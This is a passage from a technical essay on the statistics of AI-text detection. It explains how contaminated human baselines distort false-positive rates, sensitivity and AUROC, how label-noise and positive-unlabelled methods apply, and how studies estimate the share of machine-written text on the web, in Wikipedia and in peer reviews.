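A threshold that flags 1% of the baseline gives a false-positive rate of 1% only if the baseline is clean. If it is contaminated, machine texts take up some of that 1%:

(1 − ε) × FPR + ε × TPR = 0.01

Neither term can be negative, so ε × TPR can't be more than 0.01, and the sensitivity has a ceiling:

TPR ≤ 0.01 / ε

At ε = 5%, however good the detector is, it catches at most 20% of machine text like that in the baseline. In a baseline of 1,000 texts, 50 are machine-written and the threshold allows ten flags. Even if all ten flags fall on machine texts, the other 40 score below the threshold, and so will four in five similar texts tested later.

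The table applies this to a detector that, with a clean baseline, would catch 74% of machine text, as Binoculars did in Shill and Nandi's test. The last two columns make the simplifying assumption that human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width. The ceiling does not depend on the shape of the curves.

| Machine text in the baseline (ε) | Ceiling on sensitivity | Sensitivity in the example | True FPR in the example |
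|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 74% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 62% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 50% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 0.007% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.001% |

The true false-positive rate falls along with the sensitivity, so this error makes the detector flag less human writing but miss more machine text. A school might not notice, because few people complain when a detector flags hardly anyone.

A few mislabelled texts can raise a detector's threshold. Shill and Nandi set their threshold on 720 human texts, about seven of which scored above it. If seven of the 720 had been machine texts that outscored every human text, the threshold would have risen to about the highest human score.

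Statisticians face the same problem in outlier detection, where a program learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that hidden outliers in the reference data often push the false-alarm rate well below its target, which can make the program miss many more real outliers. The false-alarm rate can instead rise above its target if the hidden outliers get lower scores than normal data.

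Some machine text does score lower than human text, as Binoculars' results on MPT showed. But even if a detector flagged none of the hidden machine texts, its false-positive rate would rise only to 0.01 / (1 − ε), or 1.05% at ε = 5%. Contamination can therefore remove most of a detector's sensitivity but can barely raise the rate of false accusations.

Cleaning the baseline with the same detector is riskier for writers. If a developer removes every text that the detector flags at a 1% threshold, then sets a new threshold to flag 1% of what remains, the detector will flag too much human writing. The removed texts include the 1% of human texts with the highest scores, and the new threshold flags nearly another 1% below them. The detector will then flag about 2% of human writing instead of the intended 1%.

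### Measured false-positive rates

Once the threshold is fixed, a tester who believes the baseline is clean will report m as the false-positive rate. Take a detector with a true rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 95%, and a baseline with ε = 10%:

m = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0959

If 1,000 of 10,000 texts labelled human are actually machine text, a detector that flags 95% of machine texts and 0.1% of human texts would flag 959 of the 10,000. It would be right about 950 of those, but they would be counted as errors, so its false-positive rate would appear to be 9.6%, 96 times the true rate. In DetectRL's faulty test set, a third of the texts labelled human are machine text, so even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 33%.

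Contamination can also make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a second detector flags 1% of human texts and detects only half of machine text. Its measured false-positive rate on the same baseline is 5.9%, which is lower than the first detector's, although its true rate is ten times as high.

As long as a detector flags machine text more often than human text, contamination can only raise the measured false-positive rate, m, above the true rate, so a low m means the true rate is also low. A low m also limits how much machine text the baseline can hold, since ε × TPR can't exceed m. If a detector with 95% sensitivity flags 0.1% of a baseline, no more than about 0.1% of the baseline can be machine text of the kind it catches. This reasoning fails if someone has already filtered the baseline with that detector or a similar one.

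A tester who knows ε and the sensitivity can work back to the true rate:

FPR = (m − ε × TPR) / (1 − ε)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives a general version that also allows for human texts mislabelled as machine. The formula is exact, but a small error in ε can make the result badly wrong. In the example above, the correct ε of 10% recovers the true rate of 0.1%. A tester who assumed 9% would calculate a rate of 1.1%, and one who assumed 11% would get an impossible −1.0%.

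### Very low error rates

Vendors of the best commercial detectors now advertise false-positive rates below one in 10,000. To confirm such a rate, a tester needs a very large set of human writing with almost no AI text in it.

The size follows from the chance of seeing no flags. If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, and the texts are independent of one another, then the chance that it flags none of n human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

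(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 human texts, none of them flagged. The same formula gives 30,000 texts for a rate of one in 10,000 and 73,000 for Pangram's 0.0041%. If one text is flagged, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000. More texts are also needed if they are not independent, for instance if many come from one website whose layout triggers the detector.

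All 30,000 texts need to be human, because a single flag fails the test and a perfect detector would flag any machine text among them. If one text in 10,000 is mislabelled, the test set will contain three machine texts on average, and a perfect detector will have only a 5% chance of passing. If the rate is one in 100,000, it will still fail about a quarter of the time. To give a perfect detector a 95% chance of passing, the baseline must contain fewer than about two machine texts per million.

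Estimating a false positive rate near 0.004% requires equally clean text. Pangram's figure implies about 41 flags in a million human texts. If 41 other texts in the million were machine-written and the detector caught nearly all of them, the measured rate would nearly double. To keep contamination from raising the figure by more than a tenth, the test set can contain no more than about four machine-written texts per million.

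Forty-one flagged texts are few enough to check by hand, but reading a text doesn't prove who wrote it. The blogger who scanned old books could compare the four flagged passages with images of the printed pages. Someone testing on recent web pages has no such record, and will be tempted to dismiss flagged pages as contamination. A tester who dismisses all of them will report a false-positive rate of zero, whatever the true rate is.

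Few collections of recent writing come close to the necessary size. Testing for an error rate of one in 10,000 would require more than 300 times as many texts as the 95 unaided ones Dycke and colleagues recorded.

### AUROC

The AUROC, the chance that a random machine text outscores a random human one, suffers less. Call its value on a clean baseline A. With contamination, a random text labelled human really is human with probability 1 − ε, and the machine text then scores higher with probability A. With probability ε, both texts are machine-written. If they are of the same kind, each is equally likely to score higher, so:

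measured AUROC = (1 − ε) × A + ε / 2

At ε = 10%, a detector with a clean AUROC of 0.99 scores 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.05, or about 0.94, and a perfect detector scores 0.95. On DetectRL's faulty test set, the highest expected score is about 0.83.

Menon and colleagues prove this as a special case of a wider rule. If, in addition, a share α of the machine half is human text, the measured AUROC is (1 − α − ε) × A + (α + ε) / 2. In either case, a detector with a higher clean AUROC also has a higher measured one, so a researcher can use a contaminated test set to decide which of two detectors ranks texts better, even without knowing ε. Comparing their measured false-positive rates can favour the wrong detector, as the example of the rival detector showed.

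The rule assumes that the hidden machine texts resemble the ones in the machine half. If the hidden texts are harder to detect, texts from the machine half will usually outscore them and the AUROC will fall by less. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a baseline contains no machine text of the kind the detector misses.

### Training on a contaminated human class

When a developer trains a classifier on a contaminated baseline, some machine texts in the training data are labelled human. Researchers call such errors label noise. The noise is one-sided here, because a developer who generated the machine half knows that it contains no human text.

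Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse the case where every member of a class has the same chance of being mislabelled. Let ρ be the chance that a machine text in the training set is labelled human. ρ is a share of all the machine texts, so it differs from ε, the share of texts labelled human that are machine-written. Suppose a training set has 1,000 texts labelled human, 100 of them machine-written, and another 1,000 correctly labelled machine. Then ε is 10%, but ρ is 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%.

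Write η(x) for the true probability that a text x is machine-written. A classifier never sees the true labels, so at best it learns the probability that a text like x is *labelled* machine. That happens only if the text is machine-written and has kept its correct label:

learned probability = (1 − ρ) × η(x)

Every probability shrinks by the same factor, so the classifier still gives higher scores to texts that are more likely to be machine-written. But the scores are too low. In the example, a text that is certainly machine-written gets 0.91, so a school that acts only on scores of 0.95 or more would never act. At the more usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags a text only if the true probability is at least 0.55.

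A developer can repair this by choosing the threshold from the scores of a clean sample instead of using a fixed probability. Because the ranking is intact, the detector then performs as it would have with correct training labels. A small set of verified human texts is therefore more valuable for calibration than as an addition to a large training set.

The repair is perfect only with unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to learn the true pattern. Menon and colleagues give an upper limit on how far a trained classifier's ranking can fall short of the best possible one, and contamination multiplies that limit by 1 / (1 − ε). At ε = 10% this raises the limit by 11%, a modest loss that more training text can offset. A large classifier may also memorise individual wrong labels, which the formula doesn't allow for.

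### Mislabelled hard cases

Contamination does much more harm when wrong labels are concentrated among texts that are hard to classify. The probability of a wrong label then varies with the text, as ρ(x), and the learned probabilities no longer shrink by a common factor. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies this more general problem. The invented figures below show how such label errors can reverse a ranking.

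| Kind of text | True probability of machine authorship | Chance that a machine text of this kind is labelled human | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chatbot essay | 0.98 | 1% | 0.97 |
| Essay rewritten by a model in a personal style | 0.80 | 60% | 0.32 |
| Very formal essay | 0.40 | 5% | 0.38 |

The classifier now gives the formal essay a higher machine-text score than the rewritten one, although the rewritten one is twice as likely to be machine text. No threshold can fix this, because any threshold that flags the rewritten essays also flags the formal ones.

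The ranking of texts would survive label noise in hard cases if the chance of a wrong label depended only on how machine-like a text is, and fell steadily as texts became more machine-like. Mislabelling can distort the ranking when it depends on some other feature, such as genre, language or the kind of editing.

Filtering produces this sort of mislabelling. If a developer filters recent writing with Binoculars, most of the essays that people wrote with a model will stay in the human class. A new classifier trained on what remains will learn to label such essays as human, as the filter did.

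Hard-negative mining has a similar effect, because it adds flagged texts from the pool to the training set as human. The share of machine text among them is:

ε × TPR / [ε × TPR + (1 − ε) × FPR]

Suppose one review in 10,000 in the pool is machine-written and the classifier catches 95% of machine text. Emi and Spero's first classifier had a false-positive rate of 1.81% on reviews. At that rate, about 0.5% of the flagged reviews would be machine-written, 50 times the share in the pool. At their final rate of 0.02%, about 32% of the flagged reviews would be machine-written. As the classifier improves, a larger share of its apparent false positives are correct detections, so a pool that is clean enough for ordinary training may be too contaminated for mining false positives.

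### Noise-corrected losses

A developer can change how the classifier learns instead of repairing the threshold afterwards. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is for each text. L(machine) is the loss if the correct answer is machine, and L(human) is the loss if it is human. Ordinary training uses the loss that matches each text's label, so it penalises the classifier for being right about a mislabelled text.

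Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with one that gives the correct value on average. When only machine texts can have wrong labels, their formula becomes:

- For a text labelled human, use L(human) as usual.
- For a text labelled machine, use [L(machine) − ρ × L(human)] / (1 − ρ).

A machine-written text shows why it works. The right label, which has probability 1 − ρ, contributes L(machine) − ρ × L(human) to the average. The wrong label, which has probability ρ, contributes ρ × L(human). The L(human) terms cancel, leaving L(machine), the loss the classifier should have had.

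They also prove that a simpler correction works, in which mistakes on the two labels get different weights. With one-sided noise, mistakes on texts labelled machine get a weight of (1 + ρ) / 2 and mistakes on texts labelled human get (1 − ρ) / 2. At ρ = 9.1%, missing a text labelled machine counts 1.2 times as much as flagging one labelled human, because some texts labelled human were machine-written. On an artificial dataset, their methods were more than 88% accurate even after they corrupted 40% of the training labels.

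Both corrections assume that every machine text has the same chance of being mislabelled, and that the developer knows that chance or can find a good value by trial and error. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most existing remedies require the mislabelling rates and calls this requirement a bottleneck to using them in practice. When mislabelling depends on the text, loss correction relies on a separate rate for each example, according to *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), and no detector developer could supply those rates for recent web pages.

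*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) shows how to estimate the noise rate, ρ, from the mislabelled data itself, using the texts that the classifier is surest about. If a text is certainly machine-written, the learned probability that it is machine-written is 1 − ρ, so a highest probability of 0.91 implies that ρ is about 9%. This assumes that there are texts no person would have written and that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. If the most obvious machine texts are also the least likely to be mislabelled, the estimate will be too low.

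A developer can avoid needing the noise rate by training for AUROC or for balanced error, the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Menon and colleagues prove that contamination doesn't change which classifier does best on either measure, and give evidence that these are essentially the only measures with this property. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise treats them as measures that a developer can optimise without knowing how contaminated the data are.

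Neither measure is quite what a detector's user wants. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts and misses 5% of machine texts has the same balanced error as one that wrongly flags 0.1% and misses 9.9%, but a university would much prefer the second. A developer can use these measures to train the ranking, but still needs clean human text to choose a threshold that keeps false accusations rare.

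### Treating recent text as unlabelled

A developer who doubts that recent writing is human could leave it unlabelled and use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known examples of a class (the positives) and on texts that may or may not belong to it. For a detector, the positives would be texts the developer generated with models, and the unlabelled texts would be recent essays or reviews by unknown authors.

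Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out a simple way to do this. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier to separate the labelled texts from the unlabelled ones. Let g(x) be the probability it gives that a text is labelled, and let c be the share of all the machine texts, labelled or hidden, that carry a label. Then:

probability that x is machine-written = g(x) / c

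This is the formula for one-sided noise in reverse, with c in place of 1 − ρ. Dividing by c doesn't change the ranking, so a developer who needs only a ranking can use g directly.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging g over labelled positives held back from training. In an artificial example with 500 positives, they labelled a fifth, so c was 0.2. Their estimate, from only 20 labelled examples, was 0.193.

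Their second method enters each unlabelled text in the training set twice, once as machine and once as human, with weights that add up to one. For example, if c is 0.8 and g for a text is 0.4, the machine copy gets a weight of 0.17 and the human copy 0.83.

Elkan and Noto tested both methods on records from a protein database. They had 2,453 records of the type they wanted and 4,906 unlabelled ones. They had previously identified 348 of the unlabelled records, or 7%, as the same type, so the unlabelled collection was similar to a human baseline with 7% contamination. Their methods performed better than the best earlier one.

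The central assumption is that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Builders of detectors can hardly satisfy it, because their labelled texts are the direct output of models they chose, in response to prompts they wrote. The machine texts hidden among recent essays come from an unknown mix of models, and their authors may have edited them to sound more human. The classifier could learn to recognise the builder's prompts and treat the hidden machine texts as human. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses this problem and notes that existing methods either require an estimate of each positive example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions.

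Averaging g over the labelled machine texts also gives the right value of c only if the wording of each text is unmistakably a machine's. But models produce many short, bland reviews that a person could have written. Suppose c is really 0.8 but the labelled texts, judging by their wording, are on average only 90% certain to be machine-written. The estimate of c would be 0.72, and a text with a true probability of 0.80 would get 0.89. The correction would then overstate the probability of machine authorship for everyone's texts, including those of honest writers.

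Elkan and Noto also explain that someone who collects the labelled and unlabelled texts separately, as a detector builder would, can't estimate from the data alone what share of the unlabelled texts are positive. They need a further assumption, such as that models produce some kinds of text that people never write.

*Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) applied this family of methods to AI-text detection, so the approach is practical to implement. Using it on recent writing would still require the assumption about random sampling.

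### Experiments with wrong labels

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures what happens when known amounts of machine text are added to only the human class of a detector's training data. The predictions above about training are therefore based on general theory, not on tests of detectors.

The closest experiment is by Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*. They train a detector together with a simpler network, which classifies several texts with the same label joined end to end. Longer texts are easier to classify, so the simpler network's outputs can guide the detector. To test the method with bad labels, they flipped 10% of the training labels at random. The method still improved the detectors, and the wrong labels generally affected it less than they affected ordinary training.

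One likely reason is that joining texts dilutes the errors. If one label in ten is wrong and the network is given three texts at a time, only about 3% of groups contain two or more mislabelled texts.

Randomly flipped labels in both classes are an easier problem than a contaminated human class. Natarajan and colleagues and Menon and colleagues both show that the usual cut-off of 0.5 remains correct when the two kinds of error are equally common. One-sided errors shift it. Random flips also affect easy and hard texts equally, so they can't reproduce the blind spots that filtering leaves.

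Wu and colleagues also tried Co-teaching and SAM, two general methods for learning from wrong labels, on a detector called ChatGPT-D. Neither helped, and in most cases the detector got worse. They argue that the methods failed because they are designed to find wrong labels, while the labels here were correct but too crude, since machine texts can closely resemble human ones. This is a reason not to apply such methods by default, but it doesn't show whether they would help with a contaminated baseline.

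*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) studies mixing in the opposite direction, replacing 5% to 50% of each machine text with human passages. Limiting the influence of extreme values raised average sensitivity for all seven detectors when a fifth of the text was human, but lowered it for five of them on unmixed machine text. These experiments test whether a finished detector can recognise mixed documents, so they don't show how mislabelled texts affect training or calibration.

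The missing experiment would need few resources. A researcher could take human texts from before 2019, replace 1%, 5% or 10% of them with machine text labelled as human, train a detector on each version, and test them all on clean writing. Repeating the experiment with machine texts that had got past another detector, instead of randomly chosen ones, would show how much more harm the hard-to-detect texts do. DetectRL's faulty training set offers a more extreme test, because the source records supply the correct labels for comparison.

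## Judging detectors without a clean sample of new human writing

A tester who can't tell which recent texts are human can still run a detector on old and new writing and compare how often it flags each. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues did this with 306 published English abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. They ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on all of them and counted any score of 0.50 or more as a flag.

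Neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts. Among the recent ones, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The team also had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of every abstract without showing it the rest of the paper. The table shows how often the detectors flagged the recent abstracts before and after this light rewriting.

| Field | Pangram, original | GPTZero, original | Pangram, rewritten | GPTZero, rewritten |
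|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% | 73.7% | 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% | 69.9% | 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% | 92.4% | 58.2% |

The rewriting stands in for the kind of AI help that many institutions allow. Depending on the detector and the period, between 38% and 80% of the rewritten abstracts drew a flag. The prompt asked for at least some changes and did not limit them to grammar, so it probably altered more than a spelling check would. (Humaniser tools, which rewrite text to avoid detection, sharply reduced detection.)

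### One equation, two unknowns

Some authors of the recent abstracts may have used a model. Others may have written unaided in a style that has moved closer to machine prose, so that the detectors mistake them more often. Karr and colleagues therefore call the 14.9% a flag rate and not a false-positive rate. If π is the share of abstracts that a model wrote or edited, then:

flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × FPR

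The experiment supplies the flag rate, and the rewritten abstracts suggest a sensitivity of about 80% for Pangram. That leaves π and the false-positive rate, and many pairs of values fit equally well:

- If the false-positive rate is still zero, a model edited about 19% of the abstracts.
- If a model edited 10% of them, the false-positive rate is 7.7%.
- If nobody used a model, the false-positive rate is 14.9%.

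Scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words and more academic vocabulary. But Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so the subject alone can't explain the high rates in those two fields. The differences between fields don't show whether theologians use models more than chemists do or whether their unaided prose has changed more.

Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after they were rewritten. If it had flagged the same share of the recent abstracts that it first passed as human, and still flagged all the others, it would have flagged about 70% of the rewritten recent abstracts, but it flagged 80%. So even the recent abstracts that Pangram first passed seem to have been closer to machine prose than the older ones were. Light AI editing would have this effect, but so would a change in how people write.

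Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 left the flag rate on recent abstracts at 14.9%, which is weak evidence of AI use. If human style had only drifted slightly, many scores should have been just above 0.5, and the higher threshold would have lowered the rate. The evidence is weak because classifiers of this kind often give scores close to 0 or 1, so a small change in style might produce a large change in score.

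### Flag rates as ceilings

The share of recent texts that a detector flags is an upper limit on its false-positive rate, as it is with a contaminated baseline. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, but the sample had only 95 abstracts, so the true limit could be as high as 7%.

Larger samples set tighter upper limits on a detector's false-positive rate. Pangram flagged 0.7% of the news articles that three leading American newspapers published in mid-2025. Even if a person wrote every flagged article unaided, Pangram's false-positive rate on such articles was under 1%. Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero on 3,000 Reddit comments from 2024 about contentious political topics, each at least 100 words long, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. These results are direct evidence about new human writing, and they didn't require anyone to establish who wrote it.

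A ceiling is informative only where the detector flags few texts. For theology abstracts it is 26.6%, which rules out very little. It is also likely to be high for student essays and job applications, where many writers use language models and false accusations do the most damage.

The sample also has to be new writing. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in about 1% of .edu pages in early 2026, but many of the pages it checked may be years old. A detector could make mistakes several times as often on new pages as on old ones without changing the overall figure much.

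### Correcting a flag rate

If a tester knows both of a detector's error rates, the equation above gives the prevalence:

π = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the same reasoning. The flag rate equals the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) when none of the text is machine-written, and the sensitivity when all of it is. The formula calculates how far the observed rate is from the first value to the second, as a fraction of the distance between them.

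Suppose Open Pangram flags 26.8% of a set of English web pages. With a sensitivity of 0.725 and a specificity of 0.955, the prevalence is:

π = (0.268 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.223 / 0.680 = 32.8%

The specificity of 0.955 comes from old pages. If it has slipped to 0.90 on new writing, the same flags give a different answer:

π = (0.268 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.168 / 0.625 = 26.9%

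About 590 out of 10,000 pages would be counted as human-written instead of machine-written, although the detector's output is identical. In this range, each percentage point of lost specificity lowers the estimated share of machine-written pages by roughly one point.

The formula works worst when machine text is rare. If a detector with a false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 4% of a sample, the estimated prevalence is −0.7%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, discuss the same problem in COVID-19 infection surveys. They also object that the formula treats sensitivity and specificity as known, when researchers have only estimated them from data.

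### Estimating prevalence and errors together

Visokay and colleagues deal with that objection by estimating the prevalence and the detectors' error rates in one statistical model. Their method is Bayesian, meaning they start with a range of plausible values for each unknown and use the data to narrow it.

Specificity is estimated from the control crawls of 2019 to 2021. The detectors' English thresholds had been set to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark, but the rates at which they flagged real web pages from those crawls were quite different.

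| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The error rates therefore varied widely even before new writing was considered. The model allows for this by estimating specificity separately according to a page's language, length, type of web address and position in the network of links.

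Old web pages can't be used to measure a detector's sensitivity, because they contain almost no machine text. Visokay and colleagues instead used labelled collections, leaving out any that overlapped with the detector's training data. With those included, Open Pangram appeared to catch 89.9% of fully machine-written English text; without them, it caught 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have understated the prevalence of machine text by roughly a fifth. Measured sensitivity also varied across the remaining collections, so the model includes that variation in the uncertainty of its estimates.

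There are too few labelled texts to show how sensitivity varies with length or type of site, so the model uses one sensitivity for English and another for all other languages.

### Two detectors as witnesses

The model combines Open Pangram, which scored every page, with Binoculars, which scored only pages containing English. Two detectors give more information than one because a page scored by both has four possible results: both flag it, neither does, only Open Pangram does, or only Binoculars does.

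Medical researchers use such patterns to judge tests when no perfect test exists. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* describes a method that the statisticians Hui and Walter devised, which needs at least two tests and two populations. With two tests, the shares of the four possible combinations of results must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, six in total. There are also six unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, and each population's prevalence. Researchers can therefore solve for all six without knowing the true status of any animal.

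This method seems well suited to testing AI detectors, but it assumes that the prevalence differs between the populations, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests make unrelated mistakes.

It is hard to defend the assumption that an AI detector has the same error rates on both populations. The tester could compare .com and .edu pages, but Open Pangram's false-positive rate is more than twice as high on one as on the other. If the tester compares old and new pages instead, they have to assume that detectors treat old and new human writing alike, which is what they are trying to find out.

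Visokay and colleagues tested whether the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated. On the control crawls, both detectors flagged the same page about as often as chance would predict, so the assumption holds almost perfectly for human text from before 2022. It holds less well for machine text. Both detectors caught 1,670 of 2,891 machine texts from the RAID benchmark, compared with the 1,512 expected if their mistakes were unrelated, so the same texts tend to be easy for both to detect.

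Nobody can repeat the test on new human pages without knowing which pages people wrote. If people have begun to write more like AI, their prose could be more predictable and more like Open Pangram's machine examples. The two detectors would then flag some of the same human pages, and the model would tend to count their agreement as evidence of machine authorship.

Binoculars also contributes less to the estimates than expected from its benchmark results. It caught 73% of the machine text in RAID, but in the latest crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimates depend mostly on Open Pangram.

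### Letting the error rates change

Visokay and colleagues allow both error rates to shift once after 2021, at the end of the control period, and then stay the same. Before seeing the data, they assume that each shift follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for specificity and 0.25 for sensitivity. These shifts are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

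If a detector flagged 4.5% of human pages in the control period, the model starts with a plausible range of about 2% to 11% for the later period. For a sensitivity of 72.5%, the range is about 62% to 81%. The drop in specificity from 0.955 to 0.90 in the earlier example raises the share of human pages flagged from 4.5% to 10%, which is within the first range.

The data can still push a shift outside its starting range, as they did for Open Pangram's sensitivity to English machine text. The fitted shift would lower that sensitivity from 72.5% to about 52%, so the detector apparently misses much more machine text on the live web than in labelled collections.

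The estimate of how much of the web is machine-written depends heavily on the form of the shift.

| Assumption about errors after 2021 | Pages with machine text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 27.7% |
| One shift, then constant (15 versions of the model) | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| Gradual change in specificity (pilot on a smaller sample) | 9% to 22% |

The model with no change fits the data much worse than the versions with one shift. Almost all of the difference between their estimates comes from bilingual and non-English pages, since the English-only figure is about 33% under both.

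The pilot is more troubling, because it was impossible to tell from the data whether specificity changed gradually or in a single shift. A single shift can't explain flags that rise year after year, so a model that assumes one attributes the rise to more machine text. If the model lets specificity worsen a little with every crawl, it can attribute much of the rise to that. Visokay and colleagues therefore describe their final level as conditional on specificity having changed only once. Their published range of 22.9% to 24.4% doesn't account for gradual change, although human style, if it is changing, is more likely to change gradually than all at once.

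They also tried a version in which the prevalence never changes and the detectors' errors explain all the growth in flags. It gave 5.2%, but fitted far worse than any other version and required Open Pangram to do worse than chance on English pages. The detectors' errors alone can't plausibly explain the growth, though their exact contribution is unknown.

A detector that makes very few mistakes on old pages, such as Pangram 4, would reduce the problem. Even if its false-positive rate were 100 times higher on new writing than on the control crawls, it would be about 1%, and the corrected prevalence would fall by only about one percentage point. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of the model because its errors overlap with Open Pangram's and its maker charges by the word.

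### Why the estimate exceeds Pew's

Pew Research Center used the same open detector but got a figure of 10%. Correcting that for a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.725 raises it to only about 13%, far below 32.8%.

The true correction may be larger. Pew counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored at least 0.2, a cut-off chosen to match the results of the commercial detector Pangram 3.3. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that Pew's cut-off is stricter and so misses more machine text. If it missed half, Pew's corrected figure would be about 18%.

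The measured share of machine text also depends on which pages are tested and which text is taken from them. Only 58% of the captures in Common Crawl met Visokay and colleagues' 500-character minimum. Machine text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so leaving out the shortest pages raises the share. Pew used the whole body text, in which menus and footers can dilute a machine-written article.

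Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of all English-language captures if they had not extracted the main text. This range is entirely above Pew's 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained, although they describe the range as bracketing Pew's figure.

Pew's analysts also compared Open Pangram with Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96%, mostly on pages that both labeled human. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The same company made both detectors, so a change in how people write might well cause the same errors in both.

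### Thresholds fixed on old text

A simpler approach is to set the detector's threshold using old writing, then subtract the percentage of old writing it flags from the percentage of new writing it flags. Brooks and colleagues did this for Wikipedia, using 2,965 English articles from before March 2022 and 2,909 created in August 2024. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of the old articles, GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new ones, a difference of 4.36 percentage points. They call the difference a lower bound because detectors also miss some machine text.

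The estimate is a lower bound only if the false-positive rate on new articles is no higher than 1%. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge assuming that old and new articles are comparable. Old articles have had years of editing, but heavily edited ones scored slightly more like machine text, so this difference probably makes the thresholds stricter than necessary.

The best evidence from Brooks and colleagues comes from the articles' edit histories. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles and Binoculars flagged 96. The detectors had 45 flagged articles in common, compared with about five expected if their flags had been unrelated. Among the old articles, they had none in common. Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of the 45 and found that several came from the same few users. Most already carried warnings from moderators or bots, some of which mentioned language models. An edit history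 can help to separate machine writing from human writing that resembles it, because it doesn't depend only on the wording.

They also ran GPTZero on United Nations press releases. It gave a score of at least 0.5 to fewer than 1% of releases from each year before 2022, 1.6% from 2022 and 12.5% from 2023. People rarely change their style that much in a year, so AI use is the more likely explanation for most of the rise.

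*Echoes of Automation* (2025) applies detectors with old thresholds to news. On about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, Binoculars was right 99.96% of the time, GPTZero 99.88% and Fast-DetectGPT 97.03%. The paper counts an article as machine-written only if at least two of the three flag it. If their errors were unrelated, this rule would wrongly flag about one old article in 21,000. But Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both measure how predictable text is, so they probably share some mistakes. Applying the rule to new articles also assumes that journalists' own writing is no more likely to be flagged today than it was in 2017.

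### Estimates from word frequencies

Researchers can also estimate the share of machine text without judging any document individually. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied reviews that researchers write of one another's conference papers. They treat a collection of recent reviews as a mixture:

(1 − α) × P + α × Q

P describes how often human reviewers use each adjective, Q describes how often a model does, and α is the share of machine text. The method has three steps:

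1. They estimate P from older reviews known to be human.
2. They estimate Q by giving a model the papers and asking it to write reviews.
3. They find the α that makes the adjectives in the recent reviews most probable.

ChatGPT had substantially modified an estimated 10.6% of sentences for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing.

P depends on the assumption that reviewers' own choice of adjectives hasn't changed. Two other findings support this, at least for the first year after ChatGPT's release. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant sign of ChatGPT, so academics in general had not suddenly adopted its vocabulary. The estimated share also rose sharply within three days of a conference's deadline. Reviewers in a hurry have a reason to use a model, but a general change in human style would not depend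 on the deadline.

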